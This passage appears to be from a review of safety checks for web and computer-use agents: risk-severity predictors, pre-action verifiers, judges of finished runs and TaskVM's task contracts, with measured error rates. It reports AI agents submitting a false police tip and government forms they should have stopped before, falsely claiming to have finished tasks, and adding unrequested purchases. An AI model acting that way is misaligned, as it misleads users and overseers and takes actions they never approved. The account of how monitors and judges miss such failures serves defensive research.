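| From social and entertainment sites, both absent from training | 38.3% | 75.2% | 22.3% | 66.8% |

The trained model found 76% of the HIGH actions overall. If a harness stopped only those, about a quarter of HIGH actions would run without approval, rising to about a third on kinds of site that the model hadn't seen in training. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 5% miss rate intolerable where money or legal commitments are involved.

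Larger general models did worse without this training. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 assigned the correct level to about 60% of actions at best and detected fewer than 60% of the HIGH ones. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length improved its accuracy on most of the test sets but usually reduced the number of HIGH actions it detected. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

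The share of HIGH actions found can also make a predictor look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini found 79.5% of them on one test set, more than any other untrained model, but it recognized only 22.0% of the LOW actions, probably because it labelled many of them HIGH too. A predictor that labelled everything HIGH would find every HIGH action, but the user would have to approve every action the agent took.

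Users can have the agent stop at LOW actions as well. This would catch any HIGH action that the predictor mislabelled as LOW, but the agent would also stop whenever it added something to the basket, which half of the participants in the Magentic-UI study thought unnecessary.

Many false alarms come from misjudging what a button does. The models often labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH, although it only opened the next page. They did the same with intermediate steps in a passport application, where nothing serious happens until the agent presses Submit. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a world model like Gu and colleagues' could help predictors determine what an action will actually do.

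Even an accurate severity label can't show whether the action is the right one. Paying for the 18 December train and paying for today's train are both HIGH, whichever one the user requested. The label only gives the user, or another check, a chance to compare the order with the request.

### A false tip to the police

Submitting a form can have consequences even if it is free. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the cases, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, nearly 12 weeks later, according to *Philadelphia police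 says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of behaviour the company found. Some cases involved sites run by US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal, and considers them much less severe than the previously reported break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

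Both guards should stop before such a form according to their written criteria. Magentic-UI's prompt mentions clicks that submit forms, and WebGuard's HIGH level covers actions that affect other people. Nobody has tested either guard on this case, and WebGuard's error rates suggest that a model might still allow the submission. A judge that checked only whether the click served the task might also approve it, because the task was to do something on that page.

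In a separate case that Anderson describes, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. An instruction to stop works only if the model follows it. A harness that blocks the final click until a person approves it doesn't rely on the model to stop, as long as the harness correctly identifies that click.

### Checking whether the action fits the screen

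An action can also go wrong because the page isn't in the state the agent expects. Suh and colleagues built a pre-action verifier for this problem. Their system turns an often-repeated task, such as filing expenses, into a program, and each line of the program depends on the screen looking a certain way. If a cookie banner covers the page, a click meant for the email field lands on the banner instead, and the later steps then run on an unchanged page.

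The verifier runs before every action that writes something, including clicks, typing and scripts, but not before actions that only read. A check goes like this:

1. The harness collects the task, the line of code, a comment explaining its purpose, the most recent stored view of the screen and a list of the steps already taken.
2. A model that reads images and text answers whether the action should run now, with a single "yes" or "no".
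3. The harness takes the probabilities that the model gave to each answer and computes *p*(no) = *P*(no) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)).
4. If *p*(no) reaches a threshold θ, the harness blocks the action. It can then hand the task to an agent, repair the program or call a person.

If the reply contains neither answer, the action runs. This default is convenient for routine work, but before a payment it would be safer to block the action.

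A lower threshold θ blocks more wrong actions but also more correct ones. To choose θ, Suh and colleagues propose first running the verifier without letting it block anything. The operator decides what share of successful runs the verifier may interrupt, then picks the lowest θ that stays within this limit.

The researchers tested two verifier models at θ = 0.78 on programs for desktop tasks. To measure wrong blocks, they ran programs they knew were correct. To measure wrong passes, they started correct programs from altered states, such as a closed document or a dialog in the way. This produced 24 actions that a verifier should block.

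| Verifier model | Correct runs with at least one wrong block | Wrong actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% in any setting | 17 of 24 (70.8%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0%, depending on the setting | 6 of 24 (25.0%) |

Wrong passes are false positives and wrong blocks are false negatives, but the two columns count different things. A run counts as wrongly blocked if the verifier stops any of its actions. Each program had roughly six writing actions, so if errors were independent, a verifier that interrupted 25% of runs would block only about 5% of correct actions.

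With only 24 actions, the rates are imprecise, but the gap between 17 and 6 is too large to be chance. Qwen3.8-27B may still not be better at telling right actions from wrong ones, since both models used the same threshold and one may answer "no" more readily. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold so that both interrupted the same share of correct runs.

The test also somewhat favored the verifier. With an earlier version of its instructions, the verifier had missed certain errors on altered starting states, such as typing into an application that wasn't in front. Suh and colleagues added those errors to the instructions and then measured wrong passes on such states.

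The researchers also had to use another model to write most of the explanatory comments. In one set of programs, 99.9% of the writing actions had no comment, and the verifier then tended to mistake necessary steps, such as closing an application before editing its file, for destructive ones. The comments tell the verifier the intent behind a step, which the researchers hide from the model that describes each step's effect. This helps the verifier accept steps that are strange but correct, but a comment could just as easily lead it to accept a mistake.

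None of the tasks tested the verifier on a real payment. Suh and colleagues set θ high because they expect a separate safeguard to confirm that the user wants an action such as clicking "Pay now". A verifier that had to protect payments by itself would need a much lower threshold. Suppose a wrong ticket costs £60 and a needless question takes up 50p worth of the user's time. If *p*(no) were the true probability that the order is wrong, asking would be worthwhile whenever *p*(no) × £60 is more than (1 − *p*(no)) × £0.50. The threshold would then be about 0.8%, compared with 78% in the test. A harness that stopped at 0.8% would stop before nearly every payment, so it might as well give payments the "always" label and ask each time.

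### Exact rules and moving buttons

Some preconditions can be checked without a model. *Look Before You Leap* tests fixed rules on 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. The rules caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All the wrong rejections came from a rule that compares a command's options with its help text, which is sometimes incomplete. The other two rules check whether the command is well formed and whether the program exists. They caught half of the invalid commands without rejecting any valid one.

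In the paper, the two exact rules can therefore block a command, while the uncertain one only produces a warning. A ticket-buying agent could work the same way. The harness could block the payment if the order summary shows a different date from the request, and ask the user if a judge only flags a possible error.

The paper also compares ways of specifying where to edit a file. When the file had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number changed the wrong place in 99.1% of cases without raising an error. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced, and required an exact match, never changed the wrong place. They failed with an error instead, which an agent can recover from.

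Clicks have a similar weakness because the page can change between the check and the click. The verifier of Suh and colleagues takes about 1.5 seconds and works from a stored view of the screen. If a banner loads during that time and pushes the page down, a click at fixed coordinates may hit a different button. A click that targets the button by its label, "Pay £60", would probably fail safely if the button had disappeared or its price had changed.

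### Does the next check make the last one redundant?

Checking both before and after every action would roughly double the number of checks. To avoid this, Suh and colleagues rely on the check before the next action. Their reasoning has four steps, where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t* and *a*ₜ₊₁ the one after it:

1. The program's author wrote *a*ₜ₊₁ for the screen that *a*ₜ should produce.
2. If *a*ₜ runs without an error but has no effect, that screen doesn't appear.
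3. The precondition of *a*ₜ₊₁ is then false, so the verifier blocks *a*ₜ₊₁.
4. A separate check after *a*ₜ would have found the same failure, only one step earlier.

The check before *a*ₜ₊₁ also needs no extra screenshot, and the harness can use the result directly to decide whether to run *a*ₜ₊₁.

For many routine steps, the precondition is complete enough to catch an earlier step's failure. If the calendar failed to open, for example, the agent can't pick a day from it, and the only consequence is one blocked click.

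Wrong values are harder to catch because the next step often works with any value. In one run that Suh and colleagues examined, a program needed the date of the following Monday, but the command it used returned the current date. The error happened at step 3, and nothing on the screen revealed it until step 22. Comparing the date with the request straight after step 3 could have caught the mistake.

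Now suppose that *a*ₜ is the payment and *a*ₜ₊₁ downloads the ticket. If the agent has paid for the wrong day, the check before the download may catch the mistake, but the payment has already gone through. A check straight after the payment would also be too late. The argument is right that the two checks are about equally good at finding the error, but neither prevents it, so the order needs a full check before *a*ₜ.

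The check before the download can also miss errors in the payment. If the agent bought insurance along with the ticket, the download button still appears and the verifier has no reason to block the download, which requires only that a ticket exists. The payment's postcondition is stricter, since it requires that the user has bought exactly one ticket and nothing else.

If the payment failed and no ticket appears, the verifier should block the download. In that case, the one-step delay is harmless only if whoever takes over finds out what happened to the payment before retrying it.

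### The last step

The argument about the next check doesn't cover the last action, which has no successor and in a purchase is often the payment itself.

Suh and colleagues have two judges that can examine a finished run. One inspects the end state with read-only tools, for example by opening saved files and querying databases. The other, the step judge, compares descriptions of successive screens with the task and identifies the step where the run went wrong.

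Together, the two judges were strict. Depending on the benchmark and the agent's model, they rejected between 69.3% and 94.4% of the programs that didn't succeed reliably, but accepted only 11.4% to 40.1% of those that did. A wrong rejection only creates some extra work while a program is still under development, but after a real payment it could set off an attempt to fix a booking that is fine.

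A person then examined 19 desktop runs that the end-state judge had rejected. Three had actually succeeded, and in two of these the judge had read saved files that were out of date. That left 16 real failures for testing the step judge:

| Kind of failure | Runs | Located by the step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Visible on the screen at some point | 10 | 9 |
| Never visible on the screen | 6 | 0 |

In two of the nine, the judge named a neighbouring step within the same subgoal. The count also uses the first visible sign of the failure as the correct answer, and that sign may come well after the mistake, as with the wrong Monday. The judge named the exact step where the mistake happened in only three of the ten.

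All six invisible failures happened inside scripts. For example, one script took an invoice's month from the email's sent date. The judge saw the program's code and the screenshots but not the scripts' output. The sample also left out the most common invisible failure, a missing software library, so the judge would probably miss a larger share of failures in practice.

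## The Universal Verifier: how often judges approve failed work

The judges that Suh and colleagues built for finished runs rejected many working programs. Most judges of finished web tasks tend to make the opposite error and approve attempts that failed. Two studies from 2025 measured how often this happens.

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating the same actions. The researchers compared the verdicts of 12 judges with those of the experts. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree of the last page, was right in 69.8% of its approvals, so about three in ten of the attempts it approved had failed.

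In several of the errors, the judge accepted the agent's own account. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had applied it, and the judge repeated the claim and approved the work. Another agent was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the right box in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had "purchased" it.

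Judges were much worse at finding side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged an attempt for one, it was right about 7% of the time.

### Agreement bias

Judges approve far too much even when they can't see the agent's reasoning, so believing the agent can't be their only mistake. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LET'S THINK IN TWO STEPS* by giving judges only the task, the screenshots and the actions. They call the tendency agreement bias. They tested it on about 1,300 attempts: 910 web tasks from VisualWebArena, of which the agent had completed 47%, and 369 desktop tasks from OSWorld, of which another agent had completed 22%.

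Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, splits the judge's work into two steps:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task.
2. The model receives that description together with the whole attempt, and answers "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counts as approval.

For the train ticket, the description might mention comparing departure times and reading the order summary before paying. The judge would then have a standard that the agent's behaviour could not have influenced. These are the results for four of the models, over both benchmarks:

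| Judge | Failures approved, one step | Failures approved, two steps | Successes approved, one step | Successes approved, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

The order of the two steps matters more than the description itself. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see the attempt and wrote the description and verdict in a single reply, its false positive rate on the web tasks fell only from 53% to 51%. With two separate calls and almost the same wording, it fell to 33%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that can see the attempt tends to write a description that fits it. Giving the judge a web search tool did not help, and allowing only "success" and "failure" as answers made the bias worse.

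The stricter judge also rejects more attempts that the benchmark counts as successes, though some of these succeeded by luck. For example, an agent that has to buy the cheapest product of some kind may buy the first search result without comparing prices. If that product happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark counts a success that the two-step judge may reject.

Andrade and colleagues also used the judge during a run. On VisualWebArena, the judge checked the attempt when the agent declared the task finished. If the judge disagreed, the harness added its written feedback to the agent's prompt and the agent continued. The success rate rose from 45% to 54%, compared with 46% for a one-step judge. On OSWorld, the judge checked the attempt every five steps, and the rate rose from 22% to 27%, compared with 24% for the one-step version. In the web test, the agent and the judge were the same model,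 so the gain didn't come from a stronger supervisor. That setup used about 2.2 times as many tokens as running the agent alone.

Wrong rejections did little damage there. The judge wrongly rejected finished work in 7.4% of the web tasks, but the agent then spoiled the work in only 0.8%. Usually the agent rechecked something and gave the same answer. That is reassuring for tasks like looking up a price, but less so for payments.

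### How the Universal Verifier works

Microsoft's Universal Verifier also fixes its standard before it looks at the attempt, and then spends most of its effort on the screenshots. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a procedure that runs once the agent has stopped:

1. From the task alone, a model writes a list of separate criteria, each worth some points.
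2. It scores them a first time from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the program keeps the few most relevant ones for each.
4. It extracts what those screenshots show about the criterion, and drops any criterion that turned out not to apply.
5. It scores the criteria again with this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
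6. It searches the attempt for side effects that no criterion covers.
7. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
8. It lists what went wrong and at which step.

In early versions of the Universal Verifier, a single model call both wrote the criteria and scored the agent against them. The model wrote criteria that the agent had already met, and it also invented requirements. For a task to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify, the old criteria required ticket prices and links that the user hadn't asked for, and a good attempt failed with five points out of nine. Under the new criteria, the same attempt got five out of six and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria account for roughly half of the improvement in the verifier's agreement with people.

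The verifier matches screenshots to criteria because a judge that receives 50 screenshots at once has to find one detail among them, while a judge that receives only the last three may miss the page where the date changed. For the criterion "the ticket is for 18 December", the verifier would probably select the calendar, the search results and the order summary. If two screenshots are equally relevant, the later one takes precedence, which helps when a form has reset the date between the two.

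The verifier can check an agent's claims against its screenshots in fine detail. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but a screenshot of the abstract it had read showed 2.8%. The verifier also penalizes an agent for failing to check everything its answer depends on. An agent that names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions fails, even if nothing on the screen contradicts its answer.

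The verifier reports two results because an agent can do everything right and still come back with nothing. The process score is

*r* = points earned / points available

over the criteria that apply, so it grades parts of the task and not single actions as STEVE and Web-Shepherd do. The outcome is a plain yes or no. If the York train is sold out and the agent clearly reports this, it gets full marks for process and a "no" for outcome. An agent that stops before paying because it has no permission to pay passes on both, and one that had permission and stopped anyway fails on both.

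The search for side effects is a separate step because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do besides the task. In one case, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent added the part to the basket. Unrequested purchases nearly always turn the outcome into a failure, so it should count against an agent if it buys a ticket along with insurance that the shop had ticked by default.

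This process needed 65 calls for an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although most of them can run in parallel. That is practical for checking finished work or selecting training data, but it would be slow before every click.

### How often the verifier was wrong

Rosset and colleagues tested three judges on attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Their own experts labelled 140 attempts, and at least two people supplied by the company Browserbase labelled each of another 106. WebVoyager's judge reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge, from Online-Mind2Web, reads the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions, but not the final answer.

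The last columns in the table give Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two raters agree on a share *A* of the cases and would agree on a share *C* by chance, kappa is (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Failures approved (internal / Browserbase) | Successes rejected (internal / Browserbase) | Kappa (internal / Browserbase) |
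|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

The usual comparison is between the first, third and last rows, where the false positive rate is at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge, at least 22% for WebJudge, and 1% to 8% for the Universal Verifier. But those judges ran on different models. With GPT-5.2, the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge on the internal set drops from 45% to 10%. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier approved 36% of the same failures. Rosset and colleagues attribute their verifier's advantage to its design, and the kappa values support this, but the low false positive rate also requires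 the stronger model.

Error rates are probably somewhat higher elsewhere, for three reasons. First, the published rates imply that the internal set has only about 59 failures, so a single mistake changes the rate by almost two points, and the true rate could still be several percent. Second, the designers measured successive versions of the verifier on this same set. Third, the Browserbase labels in the table are the ones people gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons.

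That last point affects the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Before anyone saw the verifier's verdicts, kappa was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators, and 0.57 between the annotators themselves. After seeing the verdicts, people changed 34 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes were clearly corrections. In a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, the annotator had trusted the agent because it set the right filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the filtered list. Other changes may have been deference to a detailed argument, and the experiment can't distinguish these from corrections.

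The verifier's strictness also affects the success rates it reports for agents. Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The second figure is probably too low, since the verifier rejects about a third of real successes. If its error rates on the internal set carried over to WebVoyager, the true rate would be around 55%.

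### Agents that claim to have finished

Advani studied attempts in which the agent falsely claims to have completed the task, which are the ones a judge most needs to catch. The data come from customer-service agents in simulated conversations and from agents that use apps through programming interfaces. None of them used a browser. Eight model families produced 9,876 conversations, and in 1,730 of them the database did not end up in the required state.

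The agent ended by claiming success in 45% of these failures in the airline tasks, 48% in retail and 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently, so an agent may have less chance to claim a repair that the customer can see didn't work. Advani doesn't treat this check as a proven cause, because only one domain has it and that domain produced only 15 false claims. The rate of false success claims also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason at length, whose reasoning tended to include arguments that the action must have worked.

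Advani tested how well five judges could tell the false claims from real successes. Each judge's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when it had the full task specification.

The judges relied on tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated conversations that ended in confident language 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than conversations that ended in an admission, regardless of what had happened in the database. Even when the judges saw only the customer's requests and the tools' output, the best score was 0.61, and they mostly failed to notice when a change was missing.

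The app-based agents show this more clearly, because they leave no closing message. A typical false claim came after a series of requests that only read data. The judges tended to take a long series as a sign of success, and GPT-4o scored only 0.54 even when explicitly reminded that reading alone can't complete a task that requires changing data. A few lines of code could apply that rule without error. Similarly, a web agent's harness that can list network requests could reject "I have paid" if the browser never sent anything to the payment page.

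A simple statistical classifier trained on the words in the conversations detected false claims much better than the judges did. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The classifier needs labelled examples from each kind of business, since it lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail conversations.

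### Errors in the scoring code

Many of these false positive rates were calculated using benchmark scoring code to determine which attempts really failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models labelled all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every attempt the models disagreed on.

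They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the code rejected a valid answer or method. In the other seven, the task was impossible, for instance because a search engine was down or required proof that the user was human. Most of the genuine failures were ordinary. In 36 of 122, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times on a page that still showed no results.

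Such mistakes can make a judge look worse than it is. In the OSWorld sample, eight of the 57 recorded failures were really successes. A perfect judge would approve those eight and appear to have a false positive rate of 14%. Even with the two-step method, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 19% of the recorded failures on OSWorld, and some of those approvals may have been right. The web figures are more reliable, because Andrade and colleagues repaired VisualWebArena's scoring code before using it.

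Dong and colleagues didn't examine any attempt marked as a pass, so their audit gives no estimate of how often scoring code approves failed work. But in Lù and colleagues' study, experts disagreed with about 16% of the passes that scoring code had given.

### What an approval is worth

A user who sees that a judge has approved a purchase wants to know how likely it is that the purchase worked. That depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent really completes, *t* the share of successes the judge approves, and *f* its false positive rate. Then

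P(worked | approved) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an agent completes 800 of 1,000 tasks and the judge approves 90% of successes. It approves 720 tasks that worked and 200 × *f* that didn't:

| False positive rate | Failed tasks approved | Chance that an approved task worked |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 89% |
| 22% | 44 | 94% |
| 8% | 16 | 98% |
| 1% | 2 | 99.7% |

The published rates are for whole tasks of many kinds, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for payments.

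The share of a judge's approvals that are correct depends on the agent's success rate as well as on the judge. If the agent completed 30% of its tasks, a judge with a 22% false positive rate would be right in 64% of its approvals, not 94%. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, the best judge was right in 69.8% of its approvals, but by Rosset and colleagues' count only about 27% of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, the judge would have approved about 14% of the failures. A better agent succeeds more often, but its failures also look more convincing. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 37% of failures by an agent built on an older Gemini model and 53% of failures by one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

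The table also assumes a judge that approves a larger share of successes than the Universal Verifier, which approved 68% of them on the internal set. At that rate, and with a 1% false positive rate, an approval would still be right 99.6% of the time. But the verifier would reject 256 of the 800 purchases that worked and 198 of the 200 that failed, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong.

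How much a second judge helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two judges each approve 22% of failures and 90% of successes, and the harness requires both to approve. If their errors are independent, both approve 4.8% of failures and 81% of successes, and the chance that an approved task worked rises from 94% to 98.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, that chance stays at 94%. If the second judge approves half of the failures that got past the first, the chance is about 97%.

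Asking the same judge repeatedly hardly helps. Andrade and colleagues took the majority of eight answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its false positive rate on the web tasks went from 59% to 60%. When the model wrongly approves an attempt, it usually does so every time. Using different models helped a little. The false positive rate fell from 29% to 24% when descriptions of the task came from three model families instead of one. Advani got a similarly modest gain from combining the word classifier with a judge, although the two often caught different cases.

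All of these judges still read the same record of the attempt. When the page falsely reports success, a judge that reads it correctly will approve, so *f* approaches 1 for failures of this kind. The Universal Verifier's rule to trust screenshots over the agent's claims doesn't help, because the screenshot and the claim agree. If the judge also approves every real success, the formula gives *p*. An approved purchase then has the same 80% chance of having worked as an unchecked one, however many judges read the page.

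## TaskVM: when the screen and the saved record disagree

When a page wrongly shows success, the agent needs evidence from somewhere other than that page. The evidence it needs depends on why the screen differs from the saved state.

### How the screen and the record come apart

Many sites change the display before the server replies so that they feel faster. Programmers call this an optimistic update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a button that approves an agent's next step. The page shows "approved" at once, then undoes the change if the server returns an error.

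The correction can come late. *Cognibit* (2026) describes an app with a game in which players capture territory. Changes take three to five seconds to reach other devices, so two players can both see that they have captured the same zone. When an update fails, the app makes up to three attempts before it notifies the player. An agent that takes its screenshot right after the click may declare the task finished before any warning appears.

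The screen may also show an edit that the agent hasn't saved. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to rename a browser profile but stopped after typing the new name, while the field was still in edit mode. The paper's remedy is a counter in the harness that goes up by one with each edit and resets on saving. If the agent tries to finish with unsaved edits, the harness rejects the first attempt and gives the reason. It always accepts the second attempt, so a task with nothing to save can still end.

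The view may also have been correct when the agent read it but since gone out of date. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a clinic's booking site. The site showed the agent where a session would take place, then changed the location in its database once the agent had started booking. The agent could still open the original page and find the new location. Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 bookings under each of three conditions. It succeeded in none when the site added nothing at the confirmation step, in two when the site added a reminder and a link to the session's page, and in 15 when the site also showed the current location.

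In a second task, the limit on an insurance policy changed before the agent approved a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in one of ten cases without help and in nine of ten when the site showed the current policy again. Opus 5 rechecked the policy on its own and got all ten right. It may have rechecked here but not in the clinic task because only the insurance instructions gave a hint, by referring to the policy in force at approval. For a consequential action, it therefore seems safer for the harness to fetch the current value and show it to the agent than to remind the agent to look.

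Finally, a site may accept a request and process it later. "We have received your refund request" can be true even if the airline rejects the request the next day. When a change is only slow to appear, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* suggests rereading the record until it stops changing.

Some pages are faulty. One of the model-written pages in *WebRISE* (2026) had a delete function that did not delete the selected items. On a course registration page, removing one student from the waiting list left the next student marked as second instead of first.

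Only some of these cases are false success reports. A page that shows "approved" too early is displaying something untrue, if only for a few seconds. An unsaved name in a text box doesn't indicate that the name was saved, and a message acknowledging a refund request doesn't indicate that the refund was issued. If the agent then tells the user that the profile has a new name or that the refund has gone through, the agent has made a false completion claim.

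### From click to reload

Suppose an agent has to move a dental appointment from Thursday 17 December to Friday 18 December. The practice's site uses an optimistic update, but its programmers forgot to handle refusals:

| Time after the click | What happens | Screen | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent clicks "Move" | Thursday | Thursday |
| 0.1 seconds | A script changes the date, shows "Appointment moved" and sends the request | Friday | Thursday |
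| 1 second | The harness takes a screenshot | Friday | Thursday |
| 2 seconds | The server refuses, because another patient has just taken the slot | Friday | Thursday |
| 10 seconds | The agent reloads the page, and the browser fetches the record from the server | Thursday | Thursday |

One second after the click, comparing the page before and after would show the expected change, and a judge would see the right date and a confirmation. Both checks would be wrong at that moment even on a well-built site, but there the date would change back to Thursday a second later.

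If the agent reloads after one second and still sees Thursday, the server may have refused the request or may still be processing it. Reloading that early can also make the browser abandon a request it hasn't finished sending. The agent should wait before reloading and, if the old date is still there, reload once more before trying to move the appointment again.

### What has to be true before a task closes

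Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a system called TaskVM that doesn't let the agent decide when it has finished. The user's task becomes a contract with three parts:

- The desired values, *D*, are what the agent has to bring about.
- The preserved values, *P*, are what must stay as it is.
- The observed values, *O*, are what the applications currently show.

In the paper's example, a user postpones a project briefing by one day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team have to change, and a flight that is already booked has to stay the same. The task *T* is valid only if fresh observations satisfy both sets of requirements:

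Valid(*T*) ⇔ (*O* ⊨ *D*) and (*O* ⊨ *P*)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". An agent that moves the briefing and also changes the flight has failed, even though it did what the user asked.

The second condition covers only the items someone listed. For a train ticket, *D* might contain the date, the train and the passenger's name, and *P* might contain the user's other bookings. If the shop adds insurance to the order, neither condition fails unless the contract mentions insurance or fixes the total price.

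Meeting the formula isn't enough, because the desired values may have been there from the start. If the agent has to like a post that the user liked last week, it can do nothing, claim success and satisfy both conditions. TaskVM therefore requires visible evidence that the change took place. This rule suits tasks that call for a change, but if a user only wants to be sure of having a ticket for 18 December and already has one, the rule would reject the right answer or lead the agent to buy a second ticket.

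A separate verifier checks the conditions using new screenshots. It sees none of the agent's reasoning or instructions, so a confident closing message from the agent can't affect the result. But in the experiments the verifier and the agent were both GPT-5.6-sol, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separate calls to the same model can still fail in the same way.

TaskVM also hides from its models anything a person couldn't see on the screen, including accessibility labels and database keys. This lets the same method work on websites, phones and desktop programs, but it prevents the verifier from looking at the site's network traffic or querying its database. A new screenshot can show a page that hasn't been reloaded, so a verifier that looked at the dental site after one second could close the task.

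### What the agent can take back

TaskVM puts every action into one of three classes by how fully it can be undone. A reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, leaves nothing behind when undone. A compensatable action has lasting effects that a further action can offset. For example, if the agent has sent a wrong announcement, it can send a correction, but people may already have read the first message. An irreversible action, such as a completed payment, can't be undone. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows which steps it can restore and locks the irreversible ones so that nobody expects them to be undone.

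An action's class can change over time. For example, buying an Advance train ticket for the wrong day is roughly compensatable until the reserved train leaves and irreversible afterwards.

### Thirty-six tasks and their cost

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 12 kinds of task in simulated applications, with three variants of each. They compared it with an agent that acted directly on screenshots and one that wrote a plan first. The scoring program had access to the simulator's records and checked up to ten conditions per task, such as whether the target values were right and protected fields were unchanged.

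| Measure | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every condition | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Average share of conditions met | 87.0% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Tasks with the right final values | 22 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Model calls per task | 31 | 38 | 29 |
| Minutes per task | 9.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

TaskVM passed six tasks that the direct agent failed, and failed three that the direct agent passed. This lead of three tasks is weak evidence because it could easily be chance, and three of TaskVM's six were variants of the same kind of task. Still, the other agents failed in ways that the contract should prevent. The direct agent often stopped before the application had saved an update, and the planning agent changed neighbouring fields when it revised its plan.

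TaskVM took more than twice as long as the direct agent, although it made fewer model calls. The extra time went into reading the initial state, rebuilding the user's display and waiting for new screenshots, as well as verification, and the experiment doesn't show how much time each took. Two extra rounds of checking might be worth the delay before a payment but not before a search.

The clearest difference was in undoing work. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six cases that required a rollback, while the other two agents had no rollback function and never succeeded. But none of the three systems passed any of the three tasks with irreversible actions, so the benchmark results are no evidence that TaskVM makes payments safer.

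### Thirty-seven people and a recorded agent

In the user study, 37 people supervised an agent in TaskVM and in an ordinary chat interface. They watched recordings, so the agent made the same mistakes at the same times in both. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control over errors at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two people used it a total of four times with the chat.

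People trusted TaskVM more, but their interventions were no more successful with it. In each interface, 18 of 35 scored interventions had the right result by the end of the task. This extra trust could be a problem if the verifier makes mistakes, since a user who sees that it has approved a booking may not check any further.

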